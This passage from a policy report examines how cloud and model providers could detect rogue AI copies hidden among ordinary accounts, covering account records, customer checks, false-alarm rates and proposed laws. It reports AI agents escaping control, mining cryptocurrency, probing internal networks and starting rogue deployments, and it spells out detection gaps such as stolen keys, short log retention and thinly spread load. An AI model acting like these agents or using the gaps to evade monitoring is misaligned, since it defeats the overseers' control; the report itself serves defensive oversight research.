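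If the rogue copies send their requests through ordinary accounts, even those two counts will agree. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for their monitoring hardware. They give the example of an AI that searches a computer system for weaknesses. The chips do the same arithmetic whether the person in charge intends to repair the weaknesses or exploit them.

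## What cloud and model providers can see, and what past cases show

When rogue copies send their requests through ordinary accounts, the best remaining evidence is in the account records, which cloud companies and model providers hold. A cloud company rents out chips and sees what its machines are doing, while a model provider sells answers from a finished model and sees the requests. Google and Amazon do both.

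### What the records contain

Cloud providers already collect much of what an investigator would want, for billing and maintenance. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, list the customer's name, billing address, card details, network addresses and devices among these records. Providers also know how much data moves between the customer's machines and in and out of the cluster, and how much energy the machines use. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that a provider could use such data to estimate how much computing a job took and whether it was training or inference. The provider would need access to the customer's code and data to learn more, such as what data a model was trained on.

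Suppose a rogue group rents 50 H100s to run a thousand copies of an AI. The cloud company would see 50 chips doing inference around the clock and might also notice that few outsiders contact them. A chatbot service gets requests from thousands of addresses, whereas copies that mostly work with one another get hardly any outside requests. This is only a hint, because a company using AI to summarize its own archives would look the same.

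A model provider's records are closer to the work itself. Ansari's survey covers the public documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as of May 2026. All four companies count the tokens in each request, and they can count reasoning and cached input separately. The main records are these:

| Record | What it could show about rogue copies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which accounts belong to the same person or company | Fraudulent and stolen accounts |
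| Payments | Heavy spending, or many accounts sharing a card | A victim may be paying |
| Token counts | Steady heavy use, long inputs, a lot of reasoning | Customers' own agents look similar |
| Region | Where requests enter the provider's network | Doesn't show which chips did the work |
| Request logs | The copies' instructions and replies | Providers delete them, and some customers opt out |

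Payments could reveal a lot, because buying tokens is expensive. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent could write 5 million tokens a day, at a cost of around $75. At that price, a thousand copies writing 35 tokens a second each would cost about $45,000 a day, or nearly $17 million a year, excluding input. A provider's sales staff would probably know a customer who spent that much. Renting chips to run the same number of copies of an open model would cost about $800,000 a year, by the earlier estimate.

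That threshold will change, because the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year. Agents can also reduce their own costs. Bollinger and colleagues describe one that reorganized its work while building and publishing a phone app, cutting its running costs tenfold without being asked.

Providers also limit how much each account can use. In the documentation Ansari reviewed, Anthropic's entry-level tier allows 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute. A higher tier allows 4,000 requests and up to 10 million input tokens a minute. A copy that writes 35 tokens a second in 1,000-token replies makes about 2.1 requests a minute. If each request has 25,000 tokens of input, the copy needs about 52,500 input tokens a minute, more than the entry-level tier allows. The higher tier could support about 190 such copies, or up to 1,900 if cached input didn't count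 toward the limit.

A million copies would therefore need between 500 and 5,300 of these larger accounts, unless they had a special contract. Either arrangement could help the provider detect them, because a special contract involves people who ask questions, and that many busy accounts are likely to have something in common.

Request logs are the most revealing record, but they don't last long. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and some customers have arrangements that keep their content out of the logs. Google keeps its logs for 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models. An investigator who learns of a rogue group two months after it started may find the bills and token totals but not the text of the early requests. For models that Google hosts on behalf of other companies, the optional request logs go into a database that the customer owns, so they help a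 customer investigate misuse of its own account but not a provider that suspects the customer.

### Checking who the customers are

Banks have to check who their customers are. Ansari cites a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim to require similar checks by cloud companies that supply computing for advanced AI.

Such checks suit large training jobs because few customers run jobs that large, so an employee can review each application, call the company and ask what it plans to do. Heim and colleagues have in mind jobs that cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Each job also runs for weeks or months, so the provider has time to finish the review and stop the work if necessary.

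A model provider can't vet individual requests. Google's 1.2 billion tokens a second would amount to about 130,000 requests a second at 9,000 tokens each. The provider has to vet the account instead, but one account can represent a great many people. A software company may send requests on behalf of a million users, while the model provider sees only the company. Programs generate many of the requests, so account activity at four in the morning is normal. Bollinger and colleagues give continuous, inhumanly paced activity the lowest detection value of the twelve traces they list.

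Opening an account is also cheap. OpenAI's paid usage tiers start at $5 of payments, and the highest requires only $1,000. Anthropic's privacy policy also provides for collecting identity documents and biometric data in some circumstances. These checks can be useful even if they never identify a rogue AI directly. If every new account needs a valid document or a new payment card, opening thousands of accounts becomes expensive, and any reused details link the accounts that share them.

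Stolen access keys are a different problem because the account belongs to a genuine customer who has already passed the check. The best clue is a change in that customer's usual activity, such as requests from an unfamiliar network or a sudden jump in token use. The customer may notice the misuse before the provider does, when the bill arrives.

Closer checks also intrude more on customers' privacy. Ansari considers monitoring individual requests legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting. It is unsettled whether existing privacy law permits monitoring detailed enough to be useful, and the answer varies by country.

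### Twenty mechanisms and the people they work against

Ansari's survey covers twenty mechanisms for governing inference. Six monitor what a system is doing, seven verify that the monitoring is truthful, and seven enforce rules, for example by limiting an account's use or closing it. Fifteen build on commercial technology already in use, and four, including attested hardware, need years more work. The remaining one, measuring the energy used by each request, is speculative because none of the providers offers it.

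A mechanism can be commercially available and still fail against a determined opponent, so Ansari rated each one against developers, deployers (who run a model for others), users, and people who modify a model, each at three levels of capability. The mechanisms do best against users with few resources. Ansari rated 13 of the 20 adequate against these users, six against moderately capable users, and three against the most capable users.

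Against a highly capable state that deploys models itself, none of the measures was rated adequate, and only three were rated partly adequate: attested hardware, signed records of an agent's tool use, and rate limits. Most of the others depend on the platform's operator to keep honest records and apply the rules, and a state with its own data centers is the operator.

The rating that applies to a rogue population depends on where it runs. Copies that buy tokens through accounts are users. If they can manage thousands of accounts at once, they are capable users, and three out of twenty is a better guide than thirteen. Copies on an accomplice's machines are in the deployer's position. The accomplice may have far less money than a state but has the same control over the logs.

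All these ratings are one researcher's judgments, based on research papers and company documentation rather than tests. A second person independently rated the readiness of seven of the twenty mechanisms, agreeing on five and differing by one step on the other two. That check didn't cover the ratings of how well the mechanisms work against adversaries, which matter more here.

### Traffic to the model providers

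Someone watching a network can see an agent's connections to a commercial model provider but not read their contents. Bollinger and colleagues rank this traffic as the most reliable structural detection point, but they have little support for this ranking. Only four of their 14 interviews inform the infrastructure chapter, and the phrase "single most reliable" comes from one of those four, a cybersecurity director.

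The director reasoned that a frontier model needs at least 8 to 16 chips, and sometimes 72 or more. Few companies can serve such models on a large scale, so any agent that needs one has to go through them. This is a sound argument about where the traffic goes, but identifying rogue traffic is harder because developers' coding assistants contact the same addresses all day. Bollinger and colleagues accept that volume alone is a weak signal, and that only unusual scale or timing stands out.

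Another interviewee, a security engineer, described years of attempts to flag abnormal server and browser behavior automatically and said, "we never really succeeded at that." The engineer said human-written descriptions of known threats had worked better. Nobody has such a description for a rogue AI population, because nobody has confirmed finding one.

Model providers are best placed to use this traffic because they receive every request with an account attached. A company can watch its own network, but independent researchers usually can't, and Bollinger and colleagues describe agents inside a company's cloud as almost entirely opaque from outside.

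Locally run models are the clearest exception to the claim. An agent whose model runs on its owner's hardware never contacts a provider and, according to the study, leaves almost no externally visible traces. Several interviewees weren't very worried about this. One, a software engineer who builds AI products, said models running on consumer hardware costing under $5,000 were "really not that smart".

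That may be true of a home computer, but a lot of hardware falls between a home computer and a large provider's data center. Kimi K2.6 fits on three data-center chips, well below the director's minimum of eight, and a small company could buy or rent them. The best open models are only months behind the closed ones on cybersecurity tests, and modified versions are easy to find. Bollinger and colleagues cite a survey of 8,608 online collections of models altered to weaken their safety training. People had downloaded these models 43 million times. The altered models complied with 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19% for the originals.

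Traffic to the large providers is therefore a good place to look for rogue agents that need the newest closed models. These agents matter most if danger means being ahead of the defenders. Provider traffic is of little use for finding agents that can do their damage with an older model, so investigators would need cloud rental records, chip purchases or evidence of what the agents did.

Some of that evidence is unrelated to computing. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs an observatory that collects users' publicly posted conversations with AI systems. Between October 2025 and March 2026, it found 698 credible incidents related to scheming in more than 183,000 transcripts. Bollinger and colleagues point out that these were odd or deceptive outputs from deployed systems, not evidence of AIs operating on their own.

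### One large job behind many accounts

Banks look for customers who split a large payment into small ones to avoid a reporting requirement. Seferis and Fist propose a similar search for AI companies that split up a large training run:

1. The cloud company estimates each job's total operations, its operations per second and the bandwidth between its machines. A job above the threshold on any of these counts as possible training.
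2. It groups the possible training jobs by customer.
3. It adds together jobs that follow one another, since one job can continue training where another stopped.
4. It adds together jobs that run at the same time if they exchange a lot of data.
5. If a combined total or speed is above the limit, an inspector takes a closer look.

Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations and the threshold in the first step is 10²⁴, the values Seferis and Fist use as an example. A customer runs five jobs of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, one after another. Each is below the limit, but together they total 1.5 × 10²⁶, so the customer gets an inspection.

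This works across companies only if they know who their customers really are and share the results with one another or a central body. Seferis and Fist think sharing is feasible because fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training, and they suggest using customer codes instead of names. They also accept extra false alarms because so few customers can afford such a run. They support the method with argument and outlined algorithms, but didn't test it on real cloud records.

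Much of the method also works for inference. A provider can group accounts by customer, add up their tokens and compare when they are active. But the test in step 4 does not work. After every step, machines training a model together normally exchange about as much data as the model contains. For a model that fills 500 gigabytes, even a 500-fold reduction leaves an average of one gigabyte per step. A copy writing 35 tokens a second produces about 12 megabytes of text a day, at four bytes per token. Seferis and Fist concede that their method would fail if the parts of a job exchanged almost no data, which is normal for running copies.

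Providers also have less time to detect rogue copies than to detect a training run. A training run has to finish before it yields the intended model, so Seferis and Fist count it as a success if their rules stretch a run to three years or more. Rogue copies can do useful work within minutes, so a provider looking for them would have to quickly add up what is running now.

Without data exchange, a provider would have to link inference accounts through shared payment details and network addresses, similar instructions, or simultaneous changes in behavior. At least one provider already looks for coordinated accounts.

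### How past cases came to light

The known cases show which signals have worked, but not how many other cases went undetected, because a case becomes known only if somebody notices it.

The closest case to a large population hidden among ordinary accounts comes from a commercial dispute. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting answers from its Claude models in bulk to train rival models, a practice called distillation. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used 24,000 fake accounts* attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over three-quarters of the total. The companies reportedly bought access from resellers, and according to The Hacker News (2026), one reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

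That network mixed the campaign's requests with those of unrelated customers, which made detection harder. SecurityBrief UK reports that Anthropic built classifiers and "behavioural fingerprinting" systems that look for telltale requests and coordinated activity across many accounts. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Such a sudden shift could help a provider link accounts that look ordinary individually.

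A later case has enough published figures to compare with a rogue population. *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (Morales, 2026) reports Anthropic's allegation that the accounts made 28.8 million exchanges. *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) dates the activity from April 22 to June 5, and Anthropic's letter about it to a US Senate committee to June 10. Over those 45 days, these figures average about 640,000 exchanges a day, or 26 per account, which is a rate plenty of ordinary chatbot users reach.

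In total, though, about 210 rogue copies would produce 640,000 exchanges a day if they wrote 1,000-token replies around the clock at 35 tokens a second. A thousand copies would produce nearly five times as many. Anthropic called this attack the largest of its kind against the company that it knew of at the time. Anthropic found the smaller volume spread over 25,000 accounts, which is the best practical evidence that a provider could find a rogue population among its customers.

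The comparison is still optimistic. Anthropic knew what distillation requests tend to look like, while rogue copies could be working on almost anything. The counts and the attribution to Alibaba are also Anthropic's own. The campaign lasted six weeks, so a provider that deletes its logs after 30 days would have lost about the first two weeks of requests by the end.

Cryptocurrency mining is a more familiar misuse of other people's computers. *China sounds alarm over AI ‘skills’ that evade guard rails* (Chang, 2026) reports a warning from CNCERT, China's cybersecurity watchdog, about malicious "skills" (add-ons for AI systems). Some trick users into running mining software and can expose sensitive data. Because the user starts the program, there may be no break-in to detect, and the extra load on the machine may be the first sign.

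In the ROME case, the firewall alerts that led the team to discover the mining also flagged attempts to access Alibaba's internal network. The violations recurred over several runs before the team traced them to the agent. *Let It Flow* doesn't say how many chips the agent diverted or for how long, so readers can't tell how late the discovery was.

The firewall could recognize mining by its known pattern of network traffic, which fits the security engineer's experience that descriptions of known threats work best. If the agent had used the same chips to run extra copies of a model, it might not have triggered that alert. Its attempts to reach internal systems and its connection to an outside computer could still have exposed it. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the researchers responded by tightening the model's restrictions and improving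 its training.

According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), METR found in May 2026 that AI models could start small rogue deployments inside all four leading AI companies it studied.

Outsiders can sometimes find a group of agents without any records from the company running them. *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data* (Downing, 2026) describes how researchers traced a fleet of agents collecting data from Alibaba's online maps, with 1,810 scans in one day. The agents' web traffic contained the name of a proxy, a server that passes on requests, and that name pointed to Tencent's Hunyuan models. Tencent's involvement is likely but not proven. In some runs, the agents labeled themselves "claude", so an agent's own label is poor evidence of which model it is.

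This kind of evidence can exist even when the model runs on private hardware. Copies that collect data or attack systems have to contact other people's computers, whose owners may keep logs.

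## How false alarms grow with the number of legitimate users

A provider that searches its records for rogue copies has to test every customer, and nearly all of them are innocent. Even a good test flags a few innocent customers in every thousand, so a company with tens of millions of accounts would have tens of thousands of false alarms or more.

### What share of alarms is real

How much an alarm means depends on three numbers. The base rate, *b*, is the share of all accounts that are rogue before anyone runs a test. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of rogue accounts that the test flags. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of legitimate accounts that it flags by mistake. Out of N accounts, the test flags N × *b* × *d* rogue ones and N × (1 − *b*) × *f* legitimate ones, so

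share of alarms that are real = *b* × *d* ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Suppose 100 of a provider's 10 million accounts are rogue, and a test has a detection rate of 87% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It flags 87 rogue accounts and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so only 1 alarm in 116 is real. If the provider grows to 100 million accounts and still has 100 rogue ones, the same test flags 87 rogue accounts and about 100,000 legitimate ones. Investigators then have about ten times as many alarms to check, and only 1 in 1,150 is real.

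The numbers of accounts are invented, and the real base rate may be zero at most providers. Nobody has measured the error rates for rogue inference, so these come from a test by Kimpson and colleagues that looks for disguised training in a day of simulated power readings. Even for that test, the 0.1% false alarm rate is approximate. The test raised 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a hidden training run, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.05% to 0.44%. At 0.44%, a provider with 10 million accounts would get 44,000 false alarms.

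For half of all alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about *b* × *d*, or 1 in 115,000 for the smaller provider. To be 95% confident that the rate was that low, the provider would have to run the test on about 345,000 accounts known to be legitimate and get no false alarms.

A false-alarm rate also means little unless we know how often the test runs. If the rate is 0.1% per day and the provider runs the test daily, it gets about 10,000 false alarms a day, or 3.65 million a year, many of them about the same customers.

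### Why a second test may help less than it seems

The provider with 100 million accounts could apply a second test of the same quality to the flagged accounts. If the two tests' errors are independent, the second test flags 76 of the 87 rogue accounts and only 100 of the 100,000 legitimate ones. The share of flagged accounts that are rogue then rises from about 0.09% to 43%.

The assumption that the two tests make independent mistakes is weak. If a company's agents summarize its archives all night, that innocent work might trigger both a test based on token counts and a test based on network traffic. If the second test wrongly confirms 10% of the first test's false alarms instead of 0.1%, 10,000 false alarms remain and the share of remaining alarms that are real falls from 43% to under 1%.

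Kimpson and colleagues similarly warn about repeating one test over time, because something in a site's background could trigger false alarms for weeks. Tests are more likely to be independent if they use different kinds of evidence, such as token counts and a phone call to the customer.

### The same problem in computer security

Network defenders have faced this problem for decades. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a hypothetical small office network whose computers write a million log entries a day. Two intrusions a day, each affecting about ten entries, would account for about 20 of those entries. Even a detector that caught all 20 would have to flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless entries for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it flagged 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real.

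Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests of real detectors. Several had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, so only between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 of their alarms would have been real. Some detectors that matched activity against descriptions of known attacks came close to the requirement. However, in the largest trial, detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors, as a rogue AI population would be.

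False alarms also affect the people who respond to them. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but cited research on operators of power stations and paper mills. That research suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. A provider with only 1 real alarm in every 116 therefore couldn't count on its staff to take the real one seriously.

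*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every signal is costly when few users are hackers, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding when to respond.

Axelsson expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more log data while intrusions were unlikely to increase as quickly. The same could happen with AI inference if legitimate use keeps growing and the number of rogue AI copies needed to do harm stays the same.

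### What banks' alarms lead to

Banks run the largest comparable system. Their software flags unusual transactions, employees review the alerts, and the bank reports the suspicious ones to the government. According to the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, the American banks it surveyed reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed just over 640,000 reports. At banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of those reports. If that share held for all the reports, about 1 alert in 625 led to a follow-up.

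Government figures are more recent but start at a later stage, after banks have discarded most alerts. PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025* lists 374,693 reports in Germany for 2025, from which the country's Financial Intelligence Unit passed on 67,024 analyses. Prosecutors sent back 41,743 replies about earlier and current cases, of which 1,669, or 4%, concerned indictments, judgments or similar court decisions. Prosecutors had dropped nearly all the other cases. A dropped case isn't necessarily a false alarm, because its information can still help an investigation into another crime.

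American figures suggest that the reports are more useful for adding to an investigation than for starting one. FinCEN is the US Treasury office that collects them, along with routine reports of large cash transactions. Its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million reports of suspicious activity. Of the criminal investigations that the US tax agency opened that year, 11.7% began with one of these filings, but 88.6% had at least one filing about the main suspect. FIU-the Netherlands' *2025 Annual review* (2026) shows that 12,143 of the 15,068 case files it produced concerned people whom investigators already suspected. A model provider's records may likewise be most useful once something else, such as a break-in at another company, has pointed to a suspect.

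Critics think even this may be too favorable. Anthony (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, argues that FinCEN doesn't publish the data needed to evaluate the system. Thomson Reuters says it is still unclear whether the reports produce meaningful results for law enforcement, and expects AI agents to increase the number of reports.

More reports have not reliably produced more leads. Dutch reports rose from over 2 million in 2023 to almost 3.5 million in 2024, according to FIU-the Netherlands' *Annual review 2024*, while the number of transactions the unit declared suspicious fell from 180,578 to 118,408. Germany's Financial Intelligence Unit received 265,708 reports in 2024, according to its *Jahresbericht 2024*. In 2025, reports rose 41% while the number of analyses the unit passed on fell 24%. The extra reports may not have caused either fall. Part of the Dutch increase came from credit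 card companies that had to report old fraud cases, and the German unit attributes its lower output to concentrating on riskier cases.

In 2025, 60% of Dutch reports came from fixed triggers, such as a card payment above €15,000. The other 40% came from companies that suspected a crime and explained why. These accounted for about 87% of the transactions declared suspicious, so a report based on suspicion was roughly ten times as likely to be useful as one from a fixed trigger. The Dutch experience suggests that a fixed limit on tokens, though easy to write into a rule for AI providers, would produce mostly poor leads.

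### Two kinds of noise

When an observer sees only a total, such as a building's power use, ordinary variation in legitimate work can hide the rogue copies completely. Engineers call this variation noise, a word that covers both random fluctuation and errors in the observer's model. These two grow at very different rates as the number of legitimate users increases.

Random fluctuations in server load partly cancel, as the power swings of unsynchronized chips do. If M servers vary independently, each with a standard deviation of σ, the standard deviation of their total load is only √M × σ. For a million servers, each with a standard deviation of 20% of one server's load, that is 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 servers' worth of load. An alarm threshold of three standard deviations is therefore 600 servers' worth, or 0.06% of the fleet.

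Modeling errors don't cancel. If the observer underestimates the energy that legitimate requests need by 1%, the estimate is too low on every server, and the error is

M × 1% = 10,000 servers

If the fleet grows to four million servers, the threshold for random fluctuation doubles to 1,200, while the modeling error quadruples to 40,000. Modeling error is also why the bound on hidden work is so loose.

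Variation between chips can average out or become an error that grows in proportion to the number of servers, depending on how the verifier measures it. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* found that energy limits agreed to within 2 to 3% across chips of the same model. If a verifier tests one chip that is 2.5% more efficient than average and applies the result to a million servers, the estimate will be off by the equivalent of 25,000 servers. If chips typically differ from the average by 2.5%, testing 100 randomly chosen ones would reduce the typical error to 0.25%, or 2,500 servers. However, averaging can't remove an error that all the test chips share, such as one caused by better cooling than the chips in the data center have.

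Demand on different servers tends to rise and fall together because most customers are awake at the same times. Wilkins and colleagues simulated a 240-server site whose power use varied by 13%. If the servers had been fully independent, it would have varied by less than 4%.

Even a slight tendency to vary together is serious in a large fleet. If the correlation between any two servers is ρ, the standard deviation of the total becomes

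σ × √(M + M × (M − 1) × ρ)

With a million servers and a correlation of only 0.01 between them, the standard deviation is about 20,000 servers, compared with 200 if they varied independently. The three-standard-deviation threshold therefore rises from 600 to 60,000. An observer can predict much of the daily cycle and subtract it, but forecast errors remain and affect many servers at once.

### Measuring smaller units

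A 1% modeling error can hide 10,000 servers' worth of work in a fleet of a million servers, but only one server's worth in a group of 100. If rogue copies add 20 servers' worth of load to each of 50 such groups, the total of 1,000 is far too small to detect in the whole fleet. Within one group, three standard deviations of random variation come to 6 servers and the modeling error adds 1, so an extra 20 would stand out.

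Dividing the fleet also creates more opportunities for false alarms. A million servers make 10,000 groups. If their variation follows a normal distribution, about 13 will exceed three standard deviations by chance at every check. Raising the threshold to 4.75 standard deviations, or 9.5 servers, reduces this to one false alarm per hundred checks. A fleet ten times as large would need a threshold of about 10.4 servers to keep false alarms equally rare, so the size of the whole fleet hardly affects the threshold. Real loads probably have more extreme values than a normal distribution, which would push the threshold higher.

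Measuring groups of servers helps much less if the rogue work is spread thinly across all the groups. A thousand servers' worth of work would add only a tenth of a server's worth to each group. For a model provider, accounts are often better to measure than servers, because the provider can count each account's tokens exactly, whichever chips generate them.

Smaller units cost more to monitor. The provider in this example needs 10,000 meters instead of one, and people to respond to their alarms. The banks in the 2017 survey employed over 14,000 people on compliance and spent about $2.4 billion, which is roughly $150 per alert and one employee for every 1,100 alerts. At that rate, 10,000 false alarms would occupy nine people for a year. If the provider got that many every day, it would need about 3,200 people. The number could be lower, because the banks' employees had other duties.

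Serious alarms take much longer to handle. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings* cites a 2024 survey in which banks took an average of 21.41 hours to complete one report, ten times FinCEN's estimate.

Privacy also gets harder to protect as the monitored units get smaller. A power reading from 100 busy servers reveals little about any customer, but a record of one account's requests may reveal a lot.

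### Adding up evidence over time and across accounts

Evidence that is too weak to act on can become strong when an observer collects enough of it. Suppose a provider gives every account a daily score for unusual activity, and a rogue account scores half a standard deviation above normal on average. One day's score is almost useless. But over *n* days the excess grows in proportion to *n*, while random variation grows only as √*n*. If the provider knows that *k* accounts belong together, it can add their scores in the same way, so

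strength of evidence = 0.5 × √(*n* × *k*) standard deviations

A single account takes 100 days to reach five standard deviations, while a group of 100 linked accounts takes one day. A large group can therefore be much easier to find than any of its members. For example, the 25,000 accounts that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba stood out only as a group.

Linking accounts also raises the base rate. Suppose 5,000 of a provider's customers have about 100 linked accounts each, and one of these customers is the rogue group. Testing each customer's accounts together, with the same error rates as before, has an 87% chance of catching the group and raises about five false alarms. Around 15% of alarms would then be real, up from less than 1%, and a provider can investigate five or six customers thoroughly.

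The provider needs a good reason to link the accounts. Ten million accounts form about 50 trillion pairs, so a method that wrongly matched one pair in a million would produce about 50 million false matches. Shared payment cards or identity documents can narrow the search before the provider compares behavior.

Financial investigators have had both successes and failures with linking reports. In 2025, files from FIU-the Netherlands' own investigations made up 17% of its case files but contained 41% of the suspicious transactions. These files averaged about 15 transactions each, compared with about 4 in files on people already under investigation. According to PayTechLaw, investigators in a German call-center fraud case connected 110 reports and identified 35 more people and 10 shell companies. But a credit card fraud that affected more than 4.3 million cardholders continued for years despite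 several hundred reports, and the annual report of Germany's financial intelligence unit does not explain why.

A rogue population could also have accounts at several companies, each of which would see only part of it. American law lets banks share information with each other about suspected money laundering and terrorism, and more than 7,200 financial institutions have registered to do so. But according to FinCEN, only about 65,000 reports in fiscal 2025, or 1.4% of the total, mentioned such sharing.

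Watching for longer helps only if each new measurement contains some evidence. When Kimpson and colleagues combined five-minute power readings, their test flagged 44% of the hardest training runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Most of the rest gave no evidence on average, so the test would never have flagged them.

Evidence also builds up against legitimate customers with unusual habits. If one customer in a thousand runs agents around the clock, much as a rogue group would, a provider with 10 million customers has 10,000 of them. Another month of token counts would only add to the evidence against them all. To clear them, the provider has to compare each customer's usage with that customer's own history, or find out what the agents are doing and who set them to work.

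## Proposed rules for large inference deployments and the computing they miss

A provider can investigate unusual customers, but the laws that regulate AI by the amount of computing it uses don't require this, because they apply to training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Ansari compared this rule with its American and British counterparts and found that none of the three imposes any duties for inference, so a developer's duties are the same whether it runs one copy of the model or ten million.

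An American executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and cloud companies to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. The Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting requirements for developers and computing clusters (Shepardson, *US proposes requiring reporting for advanced AI, cloud providers*). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Britain relies on voluntary cooperation. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, all three governments relied on figures that companies reported and had no independent technical way to check them.

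A training threshold can also miss a capable system. In one of Ansari's examples, an ability that would normally take 10²⁶ training operations might need only 10²⁴, a tenth of the EU's threshold, if the model uses more inference. UK AISI studied 211 software tasks and 78 hacking exercises and found that AI agents use more tokens on tasks that take people longer. It warns that tests with a fixed token budget can understate what a model can do. A rogue population with plenty of chips might therefore manage tasks that the same model failed in testing.

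The EU AI Act could still matter inside a developer's own cluster. Ansari cites a legal analysis which found that the Act applies, with narrow exceptions, to systems that companies use internally. But it isn't yet clear what its duties would mean in practice for inference.

### What the 2026 bills would cover

The U.S. federal bill that comes closest to covering inference capacity is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Bernie Sanders introduced in the Senate in March. It applies to sites used for the "development or operation" of AI models at scale, and "operation" includes inference. It also applies to any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or racks that can each receive at least 20 kilowatts. Twenty megawatts can power about 18,000 H100-equivalents at 1.1 kilowatts each.

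The bill would halt the construction and upgrading of these sites until Congress passed broader AI laws, but existing sites could keep running. The Energy Secretary would publish quarterly reports on every site and could send inspectors to verify the information. The reports would cover energy, water, noise, wages and financing, but not what the chips compute. They could still help in a search for rogue copies, because a public list of large sites would make an unlisted one suspicious.

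Other bills would collect similar information. The U.S. Senate's *S. 4213* (2026) would make data center operators report to the states or a federal administrator. AIP's *Data Center Resource Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill for a federal survey of the resources data centers use. The law firm King & Spalding describes a third bill, which combines disclosure with limits on tax breaks.

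King & Spalding also describes a bill that would create a public registry of frontier models. A provider would have to register a model before putting it on the market and give the National Security Agency access for testing, or face fines of at least $100,000 a day. But the registry wouldn't show how many copies of a model were running or who was running them.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, proposes a federal agency to monitor frontier AI systems for dangerous capabilities "at all stages of the lifecycle", which would include deployment. Their summary defines the forbidden systems by their capabilities, so the agency would have to decide how much inference to monitor and where.

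### Four proposals compared

Proposals that could reach running copies fall into four groups:

| Proposal | What triggers it | Who checks | Where it could find rogue copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identification | Renting more than a set amount of computing | The cloud company | Rented machines |
| Site licensing or registration | The size of a site | A national regulator | Large sites, including developers' own clusters |
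| Chip registries and location checks | The sale or export of a listed chip | The seller and a government agency | Private sites with missing or diverted chips |
| International verification | A cluster above an agreed size | Inspectors from other countries | Large sites in member countries |

None of the four rules is designed for hijacked machines, though some of these machines would be inside sites that the rules cover. The rules also mostly miss rogue copies that buy tokens from a model provider, because these copies have no chips to register and rent no machines. Customer identification is the only rule that lawmakers could easily extend to them, by applying it to model accounts as well.

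**Customer identification.** *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes Egan and Heim's proposal, under which cloud companies would verify who owns and runs a customer's business and what the computing is for. They would then count the customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approached a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. The revoked US order set a precedent by requiring identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies.

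The threshold determines which groups such a rule can detect. If it is 10²⁶ operations, as in the old reporting rule, one H100 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed would take about 70 million hours to reach it. A group renting 50 H100s, enough to run a thousand copies with 25,000-token inputs, would take 160 years, while a group renting 50,000 to run a million copies would take less than two months. A much lower threshold would catch smaller groups, but also cover many ordinary companies and produce more false alarms.

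Counting chip-hours doesn't expose anyone's prompts, but monitoring model accounts could. A rule could reduce the intrusion by limiting routine checks to identities, payments and token totals, and by requiring a specific reason before anyone reads a customer's requests.

**Site licensing.** A license would apply to the building, so it could cover a developer's own cluster, where outsiders currently see very little. Governments already station inspectors at some private sites. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and American meat plants can't slaughter animals without a federal inspector present.

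A license would have to require more than a count of chips to help find rogue inference. It could require a power meter that the scheduler can't alter, protected job records, and a regular comparison between the tokens the servers generate and those in the request log. Sanders's moratorium bill requires none of these. These measures would mostly help operators who want to find intruders, and a license would make careless operators keep these records too.

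**Chip registries and location checks.** The Chip Security Act would make sellers verify that exported AI chips stay where they are supposed to be. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The department could choose among several kinds, including periodic audits of the buyer's site. Rehman argues that inspections should instead be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections can be.

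Another option is to check a chip's location remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply after 5 milliseconds means the chip is within roughly 500 kilometers of the server.

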